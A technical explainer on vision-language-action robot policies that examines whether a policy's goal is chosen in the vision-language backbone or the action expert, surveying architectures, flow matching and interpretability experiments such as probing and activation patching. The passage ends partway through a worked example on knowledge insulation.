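# Do the goals of vision-language-action robot policies lie in the backbone or in the action expert?

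## What are the backbone and the action expert, and how are they joined?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, a program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, built around a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images, a plain-language instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. Many current VLAs consist of two networks. The backbone is the pretrained vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction. The action expert is a separate, usually smaller network that turns the backbone's internal states into continuous movements. Engineers introduced the expert for speed and precision, but the division also suggests that the backbone determines what the robot is trying to do and the expert only carries it out.

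*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that was instructed to put a spoon into a bin but grasped a piece of trash instead. The robot was running π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The instructed goal, the outcome specified in the instruction, concerned the spoon. The pursued goal, the outcome that the movements in fact served, was the trash, as far as one can tell from a single grasp. The backbone may have failed to identify the spoon as the object to fetch, and the expert may have acted on that error. Or the backbone may have identified the spoon correctly, and the expert moved toward the trash anyway. Or training both networks together may have spread the choice so widely across them that neither description fits. Driess and colleagues suspect that training signals from the newly added expert had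 damaged the backbone. That would explain how the fault arose, but not where it is located when the robot runs.

Most of the evidence on this comes from policies that learned by imitation and perform short manipulation tasks, often in simulation. It may not apply to robots that learn from rewards or plan over hours.

### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder in front. The encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The words of the prompt become vectors of the same size, and a transformer processes all these vectors, called tokens, as one sequence. A transformer is a stack of layers that mix information between tokens through attention. Each layer compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of the matching token's value goes into the first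 token's next state. The model is trained on pictures and text from the web to predict the next piece of text. Robot builders hope to inherit what the model learns from this, such as the link between the word "spoon" and the look of spoons, including kinds that no robot has handled.

To make such a model move an arm, engineers train it further on demonstrations, mostly recordings of people steering robots by remote control. For π0, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used about 10,000 hours of them, from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, together with an open collection. This is imitation learning. In the notation of Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, which describes π0's successor, training looks for the network weights θ that achieve

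$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

where $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement in the recording. No term in this formula refers to the spoon ending up in the bin. The score rises when the predicted movement resembles the recorded one, by whatever route the network got there. Imitation therefore does nothing to enforce the division of labour that the two-part design suggests. A goal settled in the backbone, a goal settled in the expert and a goal smeared over both would all score the same if the movements matched. So would a policy that made no use of the instruction, wherever the scene alone gave the task away.

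VLAs usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, all at once. This keeps the motion consistent and slows the build-up of small errors. A π0 chunk has 50 steps. On robots that take 50 commands a second, the controller executes 25 steps (0.5 seconds) before the network processes new camera images. On arms that take 20 commands a second, it executes 16 steps (0.8 seconds). Changes in the scene during that time cannot alter the movement.

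Most VLAs also receive only current observations, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). Such a policy has nowhere to store a goal from one chunk to the next. Every half second it computes a new movement from the picture, the words and the joint positions, so if the arm keeps moving toward one goal, that is because those inputs stay much the same. When the arm is already halfway to the trash, the next picture shows it there, which may be enough to keep it going.

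### Movements as tokens, and why that was slow

RT-2, which Kadam and Parsa count as the first VLA, had no action expert. Its language model output movements as tokens, just as it did text. The usual method divides the range of each movement dimension into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token. An arm that takes seven numbers per step then needs 350 tokens for a chunk of 50 steps.

This works for slow, coarse control but breaks down for fast, fine control. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, isolated the cause with a toy problem. They trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points and changed only how densely they sampled the curve, from 25 to 800 steps. The predictions were good at low density, but the error rose steeply as density increased, until the network just repeated its first value. The curve itself was no harder, but at high density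 each value is almost equal to the one before it, so a new token adds hardly any information and copying the previous value already scores well.

Their remedy, also called FAST, compresses a chunk before turning it into tokens:

1. Rescale each movement dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data fall at −1 and 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves (JPEG compression treats pictures the same way).
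3. Multiply the wave strengths by a constant and round them, which turns most of them into zero.
4. Line up the surviving integers, slowest waves of all dimensions first, and merge frequent combinations into single tokens by byte-pair encoding, the method that language models use for text.

Because of the order in the last step, the first tokens set the overall shape of a reach and the later ones add detail. Pertsch and colleagues found that this made the robot behave more steadily. With FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens matched the original's performance with up to five times less training.

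It was still slow to run, because a language model writes tokens one after another and each requires a pass through billions of weights. Driess and colleagues put the time for a one-second chunk at about 750 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, or 1.3 chunks a second, against 10 a second for π0 with its action expert. π0 is faster because its backbone runs only once per chunk. The software stores the backbone's keys and values, and only the small expert runs repeatedly. In the π0 paper's timings with three cameras, encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, one pass of the backbone over the observation takes 32, and ten passes of the expert take 27 in total. Newer tokenizers have been closing the gap. *FASTer* (2025) combines stronger compression with decoding in blocks, and also adds a form of action expert.

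The spoon comparison by Driess and colleagues also includes π0-FAST, which writes actions as tokens and has no action expert. π0-FAST completed the task, though slowly, while π0 failed. The two policies differ both in whether they have an expert and in the signal that trained the backbone, so the comparison cannot show whether π0 failed because its expert was bad or because training the expert had damaged the backbone.

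### Flow matching, with numbers

Most action experts learn by flow matching: they learn the velocity that carries random noise to a demonstrated action chunk. Let $x_1$ be the demonstrated chunk and $x_0$ a chunk of the same size filled with random noise. For a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the training procedure mixes the two,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and the velocity along this straight line is $x_1 - x_0$. The expert $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the backbone's states $o$, and training reduces its squared error:

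$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

Suppose a chunk consists of a single number, the noise is −0.4, the demonstrated action is 0.8 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. So the expert, given −0.1, should output 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time leads to the demonstrated action, since −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

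When the robot runs, there is no demonstration to mix with the noise. The expert starts from fresh noise at $t = 0$, predicts a velocity, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats: $x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$. π0 uses ten steps. With the numbers above and perfect predictions, each step adds 0.12 and the tenth reaches 0.8.

The formulas here follow the convention in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026). The π0 paper and several that build on it write the training target with the opposite sign, as noise minus action, but still add the prediction at each step. Taken literally, this would move the example from −0.4 to −1.6, away from the action, so the mismatch is best read as a notation error.

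At $t = 0$ the input $x_0$ is pure noise and contains nothing about the demonstrated action. Any information about where the arm should go must come from the backbone's states and, if the expert receives them directly, the joint positions. In the π0 paper, Black and colleagues draw more of their training examples from this noisy end. They argue that predicting even the average movement from what a robot sees is hard, more so than the equivalent problem in image generation.

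Flow matching also allows for more than one acceptable movement. Suppose that for the same backbone states, half the demonstrations moved by +0.8, towards the spoon, and half by −0.8, towards the trash. A network trained with squared error to predict the movement directly would learn the average and reach for the empty space between them. An ideal flow-matching expert would end at one object or the other. In this symmetrical case, positive starting noise would lead to the spoon and negative noise to the trash, so the expert's random noise, not the backbone, would determine the target. This is mathematically possible, but only experiments can show how often real policies choose between objects this way.

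### A one-way connection

In π0 and π0.5, the backbone and the action expert are closely linked. Black and colleagues' π0 paper describes a single transformer with two sets of weights. The larger set, the backbone, processes image and word tokens and comes from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The smaller set, the action expert, processes the tokens for the noisy movements. It has about 300 million parameters and starts from random values. Both sets have 18 layers, and their tokens share an attention operation at each layer, so each layer of the expert draws on backbone states from the same depth.

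A mask fixes which tokens may attend to which. For π0.5 it looks as follows during training, where a 1 means that the tokens named at the left of the row can read those named at the head of the column:

| | Images, instruction, joint positions | FAST action tokens | Expert's noisy movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, instruction, joint positions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FAST action tokens | 1 | 1 (earlier tokens only) | 0 |
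| Expert's noisy movements | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The expert reads the backbone's view of the scene and the instruction, and no backbone token ever reads the expert. The zero in the bottom row hides the FAST tokens from the expert because they spell out the same movement that it is supposed to predict; with access to them it could copy the answer. Leaving out the FAST tokens, which the policy does not need for producing continuous movements, gives the core of the matrix:

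$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the backbone in the first row and column and the expert in the second.

That upper-right zero guarantees that the backbone's states are the same for a given picture and instruction, whatever noise the expert starts from and whatever movement it produces. It also guarantees that all the expert's information about the spoon comes from the backbone. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the quality of grounding, the tie between words and things seen, is "entirely inherited from the VLM backbone". This is correct as a statement about information, but the expert receives the states of every image patch and every word, at every layer, rather than a single vector that stands for "the target". Some of those patches show the trash, and an expert whose own weights favour trash could attend to them and make little use of the word "spoon", even if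 the backbone had encoded the word's meaning perfectly. Wulff and Cangelosi allow for this by distinguishing states that fail to respond to a changed instruction from states that do respond while the expert passes on only part of the change.

The one-way rule also applies only when the network is running. During training, the training signal travels back along the same links, from the error in the predicted velocity through the expert and into the backbone, so the expert helps shape the backbone's weights. Engineers can prevent this with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes values forward unchanged but blocks that signal on the way back.

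### Other ways to join the two

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open model for consumer hardware that keeps the action expert in a separate network. The expert's layers alternate between cross-attention, where the movement tokens attend to keys and values from the backbone, and self-attention, where they attend only to one another and only to earlier steps in the chunk. The expert therefore receives information about the scene at every other layer, whereas the π0.5 expert can attend to it at every layer. SmolVLA also keeps only the lower half of the backbone's layers, which gave nearly the same performance with about half the computation.

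NVIDIA's humanoid model, described in *GR00T N1* (2025), separates the two parts further. A vision-language model called Eagle-2 processes the images and the instruction, and the action expert uses only the states from its 12th layer. Middle-layer states proved faster to use and better for the robot than last-layer states. A diffusion transformer, which removes noise step by step, then alternates between self-attention over the noisy movements and cross-attention to those states, producing a chunk of 16 movements in four steps. NVIDIA reports that the vision-language model runs 10 times a second and that motor commands are produced 120 times a second. In the later GR00T N1.7, according to Wulff and Cangelosi, the action module has 32 alternating layers and by default reads the word tokens only at every fourth layer, so the instruction can enter at only a few points.

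NVIDIA also froze the language layers of GR00T N1 during robot training and updated everything else. Whatever the policy learned in that training about which object goes with which movement must therefore be in the image encoder or the action module. The architecture alone would not limit where a goal could be in this way.

The joint positions enter at different points in these designs:

| Policy | What the action part reads from the backbone | Where the joint positions enter |
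|---|---|---|
| π0 | all 18 layers | the expert |
| π0.5 | all 18 layers | the backbone, written as text |
| SmolVLA | lower half of the layers, by cross-attention | the backbone, as one token |
| GR00T N1 | layer 12, by cross-attention | the action module |

In π0 and GR00T N1, the action expert receives the arm's position directly, not through the vision-language backbone. It could in principle start a learned movement from a familiar arm position with little information about the scene. In π0.5 and SmolVLA, the arm's position too reaches the action expert through the backbone.

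The papers describe the intended roles of the two parts differently. *GR00T N1* uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, calling the vision-language model "System 2", the slow reasoner, and the action module "System 1", the fast one. Understanding the task goal is part of System 2's job. Shukor and colleagues assign perception to their vision-language model and acting to the expert, but they don't place the goal in either. Neither paper reports a test of where the goal ended up.

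Researchers disagree about which policies have two parts. Kadam and Parsa class π0 as monolithic because its expert belongs to the same transformer as the backbone and attends to the backbone at every layer. They reserve "dual-system" for designs like GR00T N1 that pass latent features from one network to another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports interventions on the internal activity of five VLAs, and treats π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T as having separate pathways. This second grouping is more useful for locating a goal, since in all three policies an experimenter can alter one set of states and leave the other alone.

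Two other models in their study lack this split. One is OpenVLA-OFT, which comes from a fine-tuning recipe in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025). The recipe starts from OpenVLA, a token-writing policy with 7 billion parameters, and makes it predict all the movements of a chunk in parallel as continuous numbers. A small feed-forward network replaces the layer that output tokens, and training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements (*Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, 2025). The policy has no second transformer that could choose between spoon and trash, so if it chooses at all, nearly all of the choosing happens in the fine-tuned language model. A policy can also be fast without an action expert, since Kadam and Parsa report a 26-fold gain in throughput over OpenVLA.

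X-VLA is harder to classify. It has about 1 billion parameters, produces movements by flow matching and uses "soft prompts", learned vectors that indicate which dataset and robot an example comes from. Kadam and Parsa list it among the policies with a flow-matching expert, but Grant and colleagues leave it out of their multi-pathway group. Results on X-VLA therefore do little to show whether goals lie in the backbone or the expert, but they help show which behaviours VLAs share regardless of how their parts are joined.

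### Writing the next step in words

π0.5 can do something that π0 could not: before it moves, it can write down what it is about to do. Given the instruction "put away the dishes", it first produces a short text such as "pick up the plate", and then a chunk of movements for that subtask. Black and colleagues, in the π0.5 paper, express this by splitting the probability of text and movement into two factors:

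$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the overall instruction and $\hat\ell$ is the subtask that the model writes. The movement factor contains $\hat\ell$ but not $\ell$, so the original instruction affects the movement only through the subtask. The same network computes both factors, but it writes new subtasks less often than it produces new chunks. The subtask text therefore also gives the policy an aim that lasts longer than one chunk, which it would otherwise lack.

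π0.5 learned to produce subtasks from labelled data. People described each stage of the longer demonstrations in words, and the model learned to predict these descriptions. Expert users also guided a robot through household jobs one spoken-style command at a time, which supplied examples of good subtasks for a policy that could already carry them out. In mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the training data, with ten trials per task, removing the subtask step substantially reduced performance on putting items in a drawer and dishes in a sink. On those two tasks, π0.5's own subtasks also worked better than GPT-4's. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned which subtasks help its own movements succeed. If so, the subtask text reflects what the robot can do as well as what the user wants.

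In a failure like the one with the spoon, the written subtask helps locate the error. If the text reads "pick up the trash", the error happened before the model produced any movement tokens, in the part of the network that writes words. If it reads "pick up the spoon" and the hand goes to the trash, the error came later, but it could still be in the backbone. The backbone has to process the subtask again, together with the picture, before the expert can use it, and it may fail at that stage to link the word "spoon" to the right patch of the image. The text therefore can't settle which of the two networks went wrong on the second pass.

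### The LIBERO tasks and the models in use in late 2026

Most of the studies that look inside VLAs run on LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects about. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study lifelong learning, that is, how well a robot carries knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones. VLA researchers have adopted it for a plainer purpose. They fine-tune a policy on the demonstrations and count how often it completes the tasks. They commonly use four suites of ten tasks each:

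- LIBERO-Spatial keeps the objects the same and varies where they stand, so that the instruction has to pick out, say, one of two identical bowls by its position.
- LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot must pick up and put in a basket.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps both objects and layout the same and varies only what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, strings several steps together.

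In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks begin with similar-looking scenes, so only the instruction identifies the goal. In the other suites, the layout of the scene can reveal much of the task, so a policy may do well by recognising the scene.

In 250 simulated episodes per suite, Grant and colleagues measured success rates of 86.0 to 93.2 per cent for π0.5, 91.2 to 99.2 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 87.6 to 98.8 per cent for X-VLA. SmolVLA reached 87.6 per cent on LIBERO-Object but only 41.2 per cent on LIBERO-Long. The simulator counts an episode as a success when the objects end up where the task requires, and does not record whether the instruction influenced the policy's actions. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some policies with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

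Kadam and Parsa, whose survey runs to October 2026, describe the flow-matching expert as the current default in frontier systems. The recent models they discuss include GR00T N1.7, Qwen-VLA, which combines manipulation with navigation, and π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026 in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). According to the survey, π0.7 accepts information about the episode and subgoal images as well as an instruction. Subgoal images show how the scene should look next, and a lightweight world model (a network that predicts future observations) can generate them. When a subgoal image is supplied, part of the goal is already specified before the backbone or the expert starts processing. The studies that have examined the internals of these policies mostly concern slightly older designs. Grant and colleagues studied π0.5, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5, OpenVLA-OFT and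 X-VLA, and Wulff and Cangelosi studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

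## What would show that a goal lies in one of the two parts?

Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stood near the same spot. Before the arm sets off, someone moves the cup ten centimetres to the left, but the instructed goal stays the same. A policy whose pursued goal is the cup re-aims and closes the gripper at the new spot. A policy that executes a motor program, a learned movement pattern that continues whether or not it still serves the goal, closes the gripper at the old spot. With the cup in its usual place, both policies would make the same movement and get the same score.

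Real policies can fall in between. If the cup's position varied by two centimetres in the demonstrations, the arm may still reach the cup when it is moved two centimetres but miss when it is moved ten. A claim that a policy pursues the cup should therefore state how far the cup can move before the arm misses. The pursued goal can also differ from the instructed one. If someone asks for the plate and the arm follows the cup around the table, the policy is still pursuing a goal, even though it is the wrong one.

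### Three hypotheses

On one view, the backbone selects the target and the expert executes the movement. This is plausible because the backbone was pretrained on words and pictures. If so, changing the backbone's states should be enough to change the target, and the expert should act on the target it receives without changing it.

The two parts may also share the goal, since imitation training doesn't confine it to one of them. The backbone might identify the cup as the object the instruction names, while the action expert tends to steer the arm toward whichever object is easiest to reach from its current position. Changing either part would then sometimes change the target.

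The sceptical view is that the policy has no goal and has only learned to recognise scenes and produce the movements that went with them in training. "It wants the cup" would then be an observer's summary of its behaviour, and the summary would no longer fit once the cup was outside the range of positions in the demonstrations.

The sceptical view and the first view overlap. Grant and colleagues conclude that in VLAs with a separate action expert, the backbone selects and the expert executes. But on their account, the backbone selects a motor program bound to fixed coordinates in the workspace. The selection would then happen in the backbone, though the motor program it selects would not be much of a goal.

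### What the wiring settles

In π0.5, the attention mask lets the words affect the movement only through the backbone's states. But the images also reach the action expert through those states, so the expert could still select the target using the image information.

The attention masks inside the backbone also affect where the instruction and the image can be combined. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares π0.5 with two other open VLAs, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. In π0.5, image tokens can attend to the instruction, so the states at the cup's patches may depend on whether the instruction names the cup. In the other two models, image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so their states are the same for every instruction. Those models can combine the instruction with the image only at the text tokens or in the action expert.

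### Why behaviour cannot give the location

Write $b$ for the backbone and $g$ for the expert, so that the policy is $g \circ b$: the backbone turns the inputs into states and the expert turns the states into a movement. Let $T$ be any invertible re-coding of those states, meaning one that loses no information. Then

$$(g \circ T^{-1}) \circ (T \circ b) = g \circ b .$$

If the backbone outputs states re-coded by $T$ and the expert undoes the re-coding, the policy stays exactly the same. But $T$ can move the choice of target from one part to the other.

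Suppose the backbone outputs three entries: the cup's position, the plate's position and the object named in the instruction. The expert uses the name to select which position to move to, so the expert makes the choice. Now let $T$ swap the two positions whenever the name is "plate". The first entry then always holds the target's position, and the re-coded expert $g \circ T^{-1}$ moves there, so the backbone now makes the choice.

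| | Original code: cup, plate, name | Re-coded: target, other object, name |
|---|---|---|
| State when told "cup" | (30, 50, cup) | (30, 50, cup) |
| State when told "plate" | (30, 50, plate) | (50, 30, plate) |
| What the expert does | picks the position that matches the name | goes to the first position |
| Told "cup", but someone overwrites the name with "plate" | arm goes to 50 | arm goes to 30 |

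The two policies produce the same movement for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Overwriting part of the state does tell them apart, as the last row shows, but copying in the complete state from another run would not, because both arms would then make that run's movement.

The location is still meaningful, because a trained robot has one particular backbone and one particular expert, and researchers can look inside both. Many re-codings would also be too complicated for a network of that size to compute, or for training to find. But the evidence has to come from internal states, and researchers have to decide how much of the work of finding the target a part must have done before the target counts as being there. They need such a threshold because the original code also contains everything needed to find the target, with one step left to compute.

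Four kinds of result would support a location, in rising order of strength:

1. Researchers can read the goal out of one part's internal states.
2. Changing those states changes the target.
3. Changing the other part does not change the target.
4. After the change, the robot re-aims at the new target when objects move.

### Reading the goal out

The usual instrument is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression. Researchers record internal states $a$ in many situations, fit a formula $Wa + c$ that predicts some quantity $z$, such as the target's position, and check it on situations they held back. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines what a successful probe establishes. A quantity counts as "realized" in the states if the best readout $\gamma$ from a chosen class $\mathcal{V}$ has an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$:

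$$\inf_{\gamma \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\, d\big(\gamma(a), z\big) \le \varepsilon .$$

The answer depends on the class of readout. In the example with the cup and the plate, a linear probe could read the target's position from the re-coded state, but generally not from the original state, where the target depends on the combination of the name and the positions. A more flexible readout would succeed on both. Architecture also matters. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues found that linear probes recovered action-relevant features accurately in π0.5 but poorly in OpenVLA.

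Probes also tend to find the same information in both parts. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the best linear readout of the target's position from MolmoBot's backbone explained 75 per cent of the variation in held-out scenes, and that the action expert also carried a three-dimensional code for that position. Grant and colleagues classified the goal with 76.4 per cent accuracy from π0.5's backbone and 62.6 per cent from its action expert. That gap does little to show where the goal lies, because the expert needs information about the target to reach it, whichever part chooses the target.

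A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In the late layers of every language-capable model they tested, Grant and colleagues could identify the category of prompt the robot had received with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the prompt made little difference to the robot's behaviour in many tasks.

### Changing the states

To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene. In activation patching they run the network on two inputs, copy some internal states from the first run (the donor) into the second (the recipient), and see how the output changes. Wulff and Cangelosi copy states from a run with the correct instruction into a run with a corrupted one. Write $a_\ell$ for the states at layer $\ell$ in the correct run, $\tilde a_\ell$ for those in the corrupted run, and $S(x)$ for the score of the corrupted run's output when its states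 at that layer are $x$. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta_\ell = S(a_\ell) - S(\tilde a_\ell).$$

Their score, the flow-matching error against the recorded demonstration, can show that the words in the instruction matter at a given layer, but not that the arm would head for another object.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses a score closer to the question. Let $\tau_o$ be the arm's predicted path without a patch, $\tau_{\text{patch}}$ the path with it, and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ the path when the instruction names the other object in the same scene. Then

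$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patch}} - \tau_o,\; \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_o\rangle}{\|\tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_o\|^2},$$

which is 0 if the patch doesn't move the path towards the other object and 1 if it moves it all the way.

The donor run is chosen to distinguish a target location already worked out from the information used to find it. Suppose the cup is on the left, the plate is on the right, and the instruction names the cup. In the donor run, the objects are swapped and the instruction names the plate, so the target is on the left in both runs. If the copied states carry the identity of the requested object, the arm should now go right, to the plate. It should also go right if they carry the layout, because the donor's layout puts the cup there. If they carry the location already worked out, "left", the arm should still go left.

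The arm stayed on course when the researchers replaced everything the expert reads at one layer or at three neighbouring layers, and the magnitude of $E$ never exceeded 0.022 in any of the three models. When the donors' target was on the other side, the same replacement at the most effective three layers raised $E$ to over 0.7 in π0.5, close to 0.7 in MolmoBot and over 0.4 in MolmoAct2.

Replacing everything at a layer does not resolve the re-coding problem, because an expert that received "plate" together with a layout showing the plate on the left would also go left. So the researchers replaced only the image tokens, only the noun or only the text in the backbone at those layers. The effect stayed at or below 0.05 when the two runs shared a target location, while effects of 0.42 to 0.88 appeared when the locations differed. An expert that still had to match the word to the picture should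 have gone to the wrong place when only one of them was replaced.

This is good evidence that the backbone works out where to reach before the expert takes over, but it covers only the first moment of each episode, 13 pairs of objects and two possible locations. The patches also don't show that the information exists only at the places patched. The researchers acknowledge that what they call a target location might be a spatially specific motor plan, so this test doesn't rule out the sceptical view.

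Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the states by the slope of the score:

$$\Delta_\ell \approx (a_\ell - \tilde a_\ell)^{\top}\, \nabla S(\tilde a_\ell) .$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by assuming that the network responds linearly. Wulff and Cangelosi compared these estimates with the effects of real patches and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed directions in the instruction, such as left and right, the estimates for several π0.5 layers were near zero or slightly positive, though the true effects were strongly negative. For π0.5, attribution patching can therefore at most suggest where to try real patches.

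Grant and colleagues use activation injection to extend patching to a whole episode. They record a layer's states while the robot performs one task and write them over the same layer's states at every step of another. This shows the effect on a full movement, but the injected states lie far from anything the network would produce in the new scene. To check whether this disturbance alone could explain the results, they injected random states of the same magnitude. The robot's movements then resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 45.5 per cent of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. A harder problem arises near the end of the action expert, where little computation remains between the states and the movement. Injecting states there comes close to replaying the recorded movement, which the robot may do without adopting the recorded task's goal.

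Researchers who want to change something smaller than a whole layer often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a state $h$ into many features of which few are active at once. In the version Grant and colleagues trained,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h - c)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^{\top} z + c,$$

where $W$ and $c$ are learned. There are four or eight times as many features as the state has dimensions, and TopK keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers label a feature by the episodes in which it is active, then remove or strengthen it and watch the robot.

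The feature labels are less reliable than they look. If the cup always stood in the same place during training, one feature may stand for the cup, the place or both. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task combinations, which Grant and colleagues attribute to several features carrying the same concept. An SAE can also reproduce the states well but lose information the policy needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged over π0.5's action tokens, the SAE captured over 95 per cent of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent when its output replaced the original states.

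### Changing the other part

If changing the backbone redirects the arm, the goal might still lie in both parts. To place it in the backbone alone, we also need to change the expert and see that the arm's target stays the same. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind on the weights. A task vector is the change in weights that comes from training on a task, and subtracting it (negation) is meant to remove the skill. In π0.5, negation in the backbone alone reduced success on the target task in LIBERO-Goal to 0 per cent, while negation in the action expert alone left it at 100 per cent.

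Two things weaken this evidence that the goal lies in the backbone. First, the task vector was concentrated in the backbone, so the subtraction may have changed the expert too little to matter, and a null result counts only if the change was large enough to have had an effect. Second, failure alone doesn't show that the goal was lost, because a robot that stops picking up the cup may instead have lost the ability to recognise cups or to turn a recognised cup into a reach. A stronger experiment would show that a change to the backbone makes the arm reach competently for a different object, while an equally disruptive change to the expert alters only how the arm moves.

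### Moving the objects afterwards

Even when an edit makes the robot reach competently for a new place, it may have changed the network's estimate of the situation without changing the goal. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* demonstrates this kind of effect in MolmoBot's expert. When the researchers edited the states that encode the wrist's current angle, the wrist turned the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for each degree they had written in, as if to correct an error. By contrast, editing the states behind the gripper command changed the command directly.

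A similar edit could shift the network's estimate of where the cup stands. The arm would go to the new place, but the target would still be the cup. Moving the objects helps distinguish these cases. If an edit has changed the target from the cup to the plate, the arm should follow the plate when someone moves it, and moving the cup should make no difference. If the edit has only inserted a location or triggered a motor program, the arm will go to the same spot wherever the plate is.

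Grant and colleagues ran a test of this kind with π0.5 on a real arm. They recorded states during one task, moved that task's object 10 to 15 centimetres, and then injected the states into the expert. The arm went to the object's original position in all 50 trials. Without an injection, it went to the object's new position. So the injected states specified a place. The undisturbed policy could re-aim over that distance, which counts against treating its ordinary behaviour as a fixed motor program.

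### An early precedent: the maze-solving network

Researchers edited the apparent target of a trained network before the current VLAs existed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

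About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (maps of activity laid out like the maze) tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. When they then set one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

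The control was only partial. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Mini and colleagues call its goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". It is also unclear whether the channels hold a goal or just an estimate of where the cheese is. Subtracting the activity that the cheese produced often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which is consistent with an estimate. The choice between cheese and corner may happen later in the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channels in the last convolutional layer that represent directions of movement and often point to the top right when the cheese is somewhere else.

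Later work suggests that networks store goals and plans in different ways. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies a maze with several targets and traces the choice to spatial gating, in which strongly negative activity marks regions of interest, rather than to specialised channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Its channels encode the direction in which each box will move, and it builds these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal squares. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries internal states from one step to the next, so researchers can watch a plan develop. Most VLAs carry no internal state from one action chunk to the next, so researchers have to look for the goal within a single pass.

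## What does knowledge insulation do?

Knowledge insulation trains a VLA's backbone to predict discrete action tokens and uses a stop-gradient to keep the action expert's training signal out of the backbone. Despite its name, the method does not guarantee that the backbone holds all the knowledge and the expert only moves the arm.

### How a new expert can damage a trained backbone

When engineers attach an action expert to a pretrained vision-language model, the backbone's weights are already useful, but the expert's weights are random. Each training step adjusts each weight according to how changing it would affect the error. The backbone affects the robot's movement only through the expert, so early updates to the backbone depend on the expert's random weights.

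Two weights are enough to show the problem. Let the backbone compute $h = wx$ and the expert $a = uh$, with input $x = 1$, pretrained weight $w = 1$ and a demonstrated movement of 1. The squared error is $(a-1)^2$, and its gradient on the backbone's weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}(a-1)^2 = 2\,(a-1)\,u\,x .$$

| Expert's starting weight $u$ | Movement $a$ | Gradient on $w$ | Gradient on $w$ with a stop-gradient |
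|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
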